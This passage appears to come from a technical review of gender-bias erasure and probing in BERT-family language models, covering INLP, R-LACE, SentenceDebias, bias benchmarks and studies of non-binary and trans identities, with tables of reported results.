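A woman at (1, 1) scores 2 for A, 0 for B, −2 for C and 0 for D, so she receives label A. Every woman receives A or C and every man receives B or D, so the label reveals gender. Yet the average score for each label is zero for both women and men. The label leaks gender because the classifier's last step, picking the highest score, isn't linear.

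To test this on BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove gender from the CLS vectors of the biographies. They then trained two linear classifiers together, one to give each biography a label and the other to predict gender from that label alone. With four to eight labels, the second classifier recovered almost all the gender information.

These labels were trained to reveal gender and didn't correspond to professions. The experiment therefore shows how much gender information a classifier could leak, which may be much more than an ordinary one does. Classifiers trained to tell professions apart, using 15 random pairs, leaked much less. But those classifiers had only two labels, and the usual task has 28.

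Predicting a hidden word is a similar task, because BERT picks one of 30,000 tokens. Even if gender is linearly guarded in BERT's last layer, the word it picks could still depend on gender. Unchanged predictions after an erasure don't prove that BERT makes no use of gender.

### BERT's word predictions

Liang, Dufter and Schütze provide some of the most direct evidence that BERT uses gender directions. Using DensRay rather than INLP, they removed one direction from every layer, which brought the probabilities of "he" and "she" much closer together and did little harm to other predictions.

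Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, applied INLP to BERT's word predictions. They trained the classifiers to sort Wikipedia sentences by whether they contained a male word, a female word or neither, so their subspace differs from the one found using the biographies. They compared INLP with SentenceDebias, which uses principal component analysis.

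Two of their tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure how often BERT prefers the more stereotyped text, ideally 50% of the time. They also measured pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when BERT gives higher probabilities to the words in real text, and how often BERT preferred a meaningful completion to an irrelevant one.

| Model | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Pseudo-perplexity | Meaningful completions |
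|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.3% | 57.3% | 4.47 | 84.2% |
| After INLP | 57.3% | 51.2% | 6.15 | 80.6% |
| After SentenceDebias | 59.4% | 52.3% | 4.48 | 84.2% |

INLP brought both bias scores closer to 50%, but it also made BERT worse at predicting text. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would score 50%, so damage alone can make a model look less biased. Without comparing INLP with the removal of random directions, we can't tell how much of the change in bias scores comes from this damage.

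SentenceDebias is more informative because it left BERT's predictions of ordinary text almost intact. It achieved most of INLP's improvement on CrowS-Pairs but less than a third of it on StereoSet. BERT's preference for stereotyped sentences therefore seems to depend partly on a few gender directions. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because CrowS-Pairs is small and scores on both tests can vary when researchers retrain the same model.

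### Projections inside BERT

In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) removed gender before BERT had finished its calculations. They tested BERT on judging whether one sentence could follow another, rather than on its other original task, predicting hidden words.

In one example, the first sentence was "My mother was wearing a polka dot dress." BERT gave a probability of 0.999 that it could be followed by a sentence about her liking to bake, but only 0.025 for one about her wanting to go back to school. In the male version, the probabilities were 0.993 for baking and 0.989 for school. The father wears polka dot pants, so gender isn't quite the only change.

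To measure this bias, the researchers subtract the probability of the less stereotyped continuation from that of the more stereotyped one. They do this for both versions and add the results. Baking is the stereotype for the mother and going back to school counts as the stereotype for the father, so the score is

(0.999 − 0.025) + (0.989 − 0.993) ≈ 0.97

The overall measure, called bias strength, is the average score of the 10% of examples with the highest scores.

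Dawkins and colleagues found one or two gender directions at each location by applying principal component analysis to pairs of inputs that differed only in gender. They removed either all of a direction or a fraction of it equal to the share of variation it explained. By combining these options, they produced 74 versions of BERT.

They also tested BERT after fine-tuning it for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The doctor prepared a pie" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman prepared a pie", so any other answer is a mistake. The fairness score multiplies accuracy on such pairs by how often the answer is the same for women and men.

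This table shows the best result for each measure, and these results may come from different versions. The last column shows general language inference accuracy for the version with the best fairness score.

| Earliest point of removal | Bias strength | Fairness score | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.038 | 88.9% |
| Final sentence vector | 0.308 | 0.123 | 84.6% |
| CLS vector in layer 12 | 0.288 | 0.137 | 86.8% |
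| All tokens in layer 11 | 0.247 | 0.649 | 83.7% |
| Attention in layer 11 | 0.194 | 0.412 | 84.8% |

Removing gender from the final sentence vector had no effect on bias strength, while removing it from layer 11, including its attention mechanism, lowered bias strength by over a third. BERT therefore seems to use gender directions while computing the sentence vector, so removing them at the end is too late. Much of the bias remained, perhaps because BERT had already mixed gender into other information or encoded some of it in directions that weren't removed.

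The effect on language inference was much larger. Removing gender from all tokens in layer 11 raised accuracy on the occupation sentences from 38% to 80%, and agreement between the answers for women and men from 9.8% to 81%. General accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

The models with the least bias on one task weren't the fairest on the other. Across 76 models, the correlation between bias strength and the fairness score was only 0.04. How much BERT appears to rely on gender therefore depends on the task, so a good result on one task doesn't replace a test on another.

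### When bias scores and encoded gender disagree

Methods that make BERT's predictions less biased often leave gender just as easy to extract from its vectors. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared several such methods on BERT and RoBERTa using their compression measure, which is higher when gender is easier to extract.

Retraining BERT-base with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slightly improved its scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but compression in the last layer rose from 23.5 to 24.6. A method that projects gender out of the vectors lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 58.0% to 53.4%, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar judged it ineffective at reducing encoded gender.

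The most effective method was to train BERT-large from the start on text with its gendered words changed. This cut compression in the last layer from 23.1 to 12.0. Introducing the changed text only after the original training reduced it to 20.3. Even at 12.0, a probe can still find plenty of gender information.

Fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When the researchers trained the models to predict professions from biographies, compression fell sharply, often below that of randomly initialized networks fine-tuned the same way. They suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may therefore come from the new classification layer.

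Fine-tuning doesn't remove gender information, however, since a linear classifier could still predict gender from fine-tuned BERT in the R-LACE experiments. A classification layer can treat female and male surgeons differently only if their vectors differ. The new layer may determine how much gender affects the predicted profession, but the gender information still comes from BERT's vectors.

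## Whose gender, and which genders, can the subspace represent?

INLP finds directions that separate the groups in its training labels, so what a gender subspace can represent depends on the labels. In the biographies usually used for training, the groups are people described as "she" and people described as "he". Labels for the gender of the writer or addressee would lead to other directions, and labels for more than two genders would allow more directions per round. There seems to be no published gender subspace for BERT based on transgender or non-binary labels, so the evidence on these groups comes from ordinary probes and from models' word predictions.

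### The same text under different labels

Suppose a woman writes in a letter, "He was the best student in his year." The sentence has one vector, but its label is "male" if researchers record the subject's gender and "female" if they record the writer's. A classifier can use "he" and "his" to predict the subject's gender, but these words help predict the writer's gender only if women and men differ in how often they write about men. Otherwise, the classifier has to use other cues, such as style and topic. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that the result of INLP depends on the data and labels used.

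*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) points out that Bias in Bios did not collect self-identified gender, so even the subject's label is a proxy for their gender. A trans woman whose biography says "she" gets the same label as other women, and a person whose biography says "they" fits neither label.

Dinan and colleagues compared the three kinds of label. They fine-tuned one classifier with BERT's architecture for each role, then tested all three on about 2,300 chat messages that crowdworkers had rewritten to make one person's gender clear. Each figure below is the mean of the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men, so a classifier that always answered "man" would score 50%.

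| Classifier trained on | Subject's gender | Addressee's gender | Writer's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's gender | 70.4% | 44.4% | 67.8% |
| Addressee's gender | 50.1% | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| Writer's gender | 47.0% | 57.3% | 78.2% |

Dinan and colleagues conclude that classifiers for one role don't transfer to the others. The bottom row supports this best, since the classifier for writers did well on writers and poorly on subjects. But the classifier for subjects was nearly as accurate on writers as on subjects, and the one for addressees failed even on addressees because it labelled almost everything masculine. The training texts for subjects also included Wikipedia pages, while those for writers included restaurant reviews, so the type of text may explain part of the failure to transfer.

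### Two labels put everyone on one line

A classifier with two labels scores each text along one direction, and a threshold turns that score into "female" or "male", even if the text is a biography of a non-binary person. More rounds of INLP don't change this, because every new direction separates the same two groups.

Dinan and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia biographies and found that "transgender" is among the adjectives most over-represented in biographies of women. A gender classifier could therefore learn to treat the word as a sign of a woman, even in a biography of a trans man.

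Suppose that three groups have these average vectors:

| Group | Average vector |
|---|---|
| Women | (1, 0) |
| Men | (−1, 0) |
| Non-binary people | (0, 2) |

A classifier trained on women and men learns the direction (1, 0). Non-binary people average 0 along it, the same score as a text with no gender cues. Removing this direction moves the averages for women and men to (0, 0) but leaves the average for non-binary people at (0, 2), so the supposedly gender-neutral vectors would still reveal who is non-binary.

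With more labels, INLP can find these other differences. Let μ be the average of all the vectors, μᵢ the average of group i, and pᵢ that group's share of the data. Because μ is the weighted average of the group averages,

p₁(μ₁ − μ) + p₂(μ₂ − μ) + … + pₖ(μₖ − μ) = 0

Any one of these differences therefore follows from the others, so k groups can differ in at most k − 1 independent directions. Two groups always lie on a line, three can span a plane, and five can span four dimensions, but they may span fewer. In the example, all three groups would lie on one line if non-binary people averaged (0.2, 0). Researchers can't tell which case holds in BERT from data with only two labels.

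INLP can remove more directions per round than the number of groups requires. If the software trains a separate classifier for each label against the rest, k labels give k weight vectors. This would explain why 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions in *LEACE*'s 18-tag part-of-speech test. Jin and colleagues prove a related result for a probe that predicts two numbers. The procedure removes either two dimensions in one round or four in two rounds, depending only on how the vectors mix the same information.

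For researchers who want a single direction for several groups, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) suggests the one that covaries most strongly with the labels as a whole. If the three groups in the example are equally large, this direction is (0, 1), which separates non-binary people from everyone else, and removing it leaves the difference between women and men intact. If only 2% of the people are non-binary, the direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves non-binary people as easy to identify as before.

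A small group also has little effect on when INLP stops. If 0.5% of the people in a dataset are non-binary, a classifier that recognises all of them gains only half a percentage point of accuracy. *Amnesic Probing* stops INLP when accuracy is within one point of the majority baseline, and a rule like this could end the run while non-binary people remain perfectly identifiable.

A third label doesn't necessarily represent a third gender. Dinan and colleagues' "neutral" label covers non-binary characters, but also things without a gender, such as a magic tree. Typical words in neutral Wikipedia pages include "volcanic", "glacial" and "excavated". A direction learned from these pages would mostly separate people from places.

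### Speakers of five gender identities

In *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024) tested whether models encode more than two genders. They found American and British YouTubers through Wikidata, a public database that lists people's gender, and collected the transcripts uploaded with their videos. The 168 speakers were 79 cis men, 55 cis women, 15 non-binary people, 13 trans women and 6 trans men. (Cis people identify with the gender assigned to them at birth, and trans people do not.) They chose cis speakers who were similar to the others in nationality, age and fame.

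The researchers cut the transcripts into segments of up to 256 tokens and kept 6,478 segments from each group. They averaged each segment's last-layer token vectors in each of eight models from the RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, which are closely related to BERT. They then used a small neural network as a probe to predict the speaker's group. Because the probe isn't linear, it doesn't produce a subspace or gender directions that researchers could remove or compare.

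When the probe had to distinguish cis men from cis women, it reached an F1 score of 0.81 with the large versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. When it had to choose among all five groups, it scored above 0.5 with nearly every model and about 0.7 with the best, compared with 0.2 for random guessing. Cis women and non-binary people were the hardest to recognise. The probe on DeBERTa-large often confused cis women with cis men, and it mistook members of every other group for non-binary people.

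YouTubers have catchphrases and favourite subjects, so a probe might recognise the person instead of the gender. To control for this, Knupleš and colleagues compared each speaker's vocabulary with everyone else's and masked the words that the speaker used unusually often, about 14% of all tokens. One speaker ended every video with "teehee", for example, and another often discussed the games company Activision. In the five-way test, masking lowered F1 by about 0.05 for every group. These are the results for pairs of groups with DeBERTa-large:

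| Pair | F1, full text | F1, speaker's words masked |
|---|---|---|
| Trans women, cis men | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Trans women, trans men | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Trans men, cis men | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Trans women, cis women | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Trans women, non-binary | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Cis men, non-binary | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Trans men, cis women | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Trans men, non-binary | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Cis women, non-binary | 0.83 | 0.83 |
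| Cis men, cis women | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Cis men and cis women, the pair that most studies use, were the hardest to separate. The number of speakers may be one reason. The six trans men contributed over 1,000 segments each, and the 79 cis men about 80 each. Since Knupleš and colleagues split the data by segment, the same person could appear in both training and test data, and a probe can learn to recognise six speakers much more easily than 79. Masking also lowered the scores most for two pairs of small groups, which fits this explanation. But the number of speakers can't fully explain the results, because cis men were among the easier groups to recognise in the five-way test.

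The probe may also use topic as a cue. Trans and non-binary speakers talked more about gender and sexuality, while cis speakers talked more about sports, travel and food. Masking only removes words typical of one person, so words that several trans speakers share would mostly remain. The probe may therefore be partly detecting talk about gender identity, which a cis speaker could also produce.

The study is good evidence that the vectors distinguish these five sets of transcripts, but weaker evidence that they encode gender identity in general. A stricter test would use speakers who have no segments in the training data. Five groups have up to four independent contrasts, so researchers could also use the same vectors to check whether the difference between women and men has the same direction for trans and cis speakers. They could also check whether non-binary speakers lie between women and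 men or off to one side.

### Gender and biological sex

The early work on gender directions already linked gender to bodies. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the association between "she" and "homemaker" but kept the one between "she" and "ovarian cancer", which they judged appropriate. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher object in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) that this implies nobody called "he" can have ovaries.

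They tested how strongly 16 language models, including two versions of RoBERTa, make the same link. Each test sentence named one of ten sex characteristics, as in "The person who has testosterone is ___". They compared the probabilities of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term for some Indigenous North American identities).

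In the largest model of each of the five families, the most probable ending was always "a man" or "a woman". It was the conventional ending for all ten characteristics in the largest Llama and Mistral models, and for most of the ten in the other three. A summary score for conventional pairings rose from 0.42 in the smallest T5 model to 3.22 in the largest Mistral model, and its rank correlation with model size was 0.89.

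That score partly reflects how rare some of the words are, because it counts an ending like "genderfluid" as unconventional after every characteristic. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the same ending in two contexts:

log P(a woman | estrogen) − log P(a woman | testosterone)

A word's rarity affects both terms equally. By this measure, male characteristics usually made "a man" more probable and female characteristics made "a woman" more probable, most consistently in larger models. The other five endings had no consistent pattern. The models therefore associate "a man" and "a woman" with sex. A gender classifier trained on "she" and "he" could learn the same association and use words about bodies as cues.

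Hafner and colleagues also compared the endings with 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the largest T5 model, all five terms outside the binary were less probable than the median noun, even though the nouns make nonsensical endings, as in "The person who has estrogen is windscreen". The largest Mistral model gave the same result for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Hafner and colleagues suggest that such models lack meaningful vectors for these words. The test doesn't establish this, because a model can represent a word well and still rarely predict it. A word can also get a low probability just because the model splits it into many tokens.

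In another test, sentences began "The person who is nonbinary has" and ended with one of 110 illnesses. Compared with "a man", the terms outside the binary generally raised the probability of mental illnesses more than physical ones. In RoBERTa-large, body dysmorphia was among the three illnesses whose probability rose most for "nonbinary". A study that compares only "she" with "he" can't detect this pattern.

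None of these sentences states a gender that conflicts with the person's sex characteristics, so they don't show whether a model would override what someone says about themselves. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) came closer to testing this by stating a person's pronouns and then asking models to fill in a missing one. The models were right 34.2% of the time for gender-neutral pronouns such as "they" and 7.7% of the time for newer ones such as "xe". These results suggest that even when a text states a gender outside the binary, a model may not carry it over to the next sentence, though later models may do better.

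### Binary labels as an approximation

Most researchers still use two gender labels. The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) counted 72 studies (68%) whose gender terms covered only women and men, 18 that included non-binary people and 8 that included transgender people.

Papers that treat gender as binary defend the choice mainly on practical grounds. Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that gender is not binary, and call their labels "a rough approximation of reality" that they use for lack of other data. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) relies on grammatical gender and argues that many languages have no established way to express non-binary gender. Including it would require a new method and knowledge of how non-binary people in each country use their language. *GKnow* (2026) leaves out gender-neutral pronouns because the models it studies rarely predict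 them, but concedes that the omission contributes to the erasure of non-binary identities.

Wikidata listed only 27 trans men with a YouTube channel, and six remained after Knupleš and colleagues applied their filters. With so few people, a classifier with 768 weights could easily learn to recognise individuals.

Critics reply that the approximation affects the results as well as their scope. Hafner and colleagues warn that correcting a model with the labels "man" and "woman" may distort or suppress its representations of other identities. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of fiction, criticises earlier work for treating gender categories as fixed reference points without asking whether they are coherent in language use.

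Two gender labels are enough to measure the TPR gap, which is the difference in a profession classifier's true positive rate between biographies that use "she" and those that use "he". Claiming that a projection has removed gender requires more evidence, because nobody has checked what gender information it leaves about people outside those two labels.

Better labels would also carry a risk, because a probe that identifies trans or non-binary people could expose them. Knupleš and colleagues therefore published their code but share the transcripts only on request.
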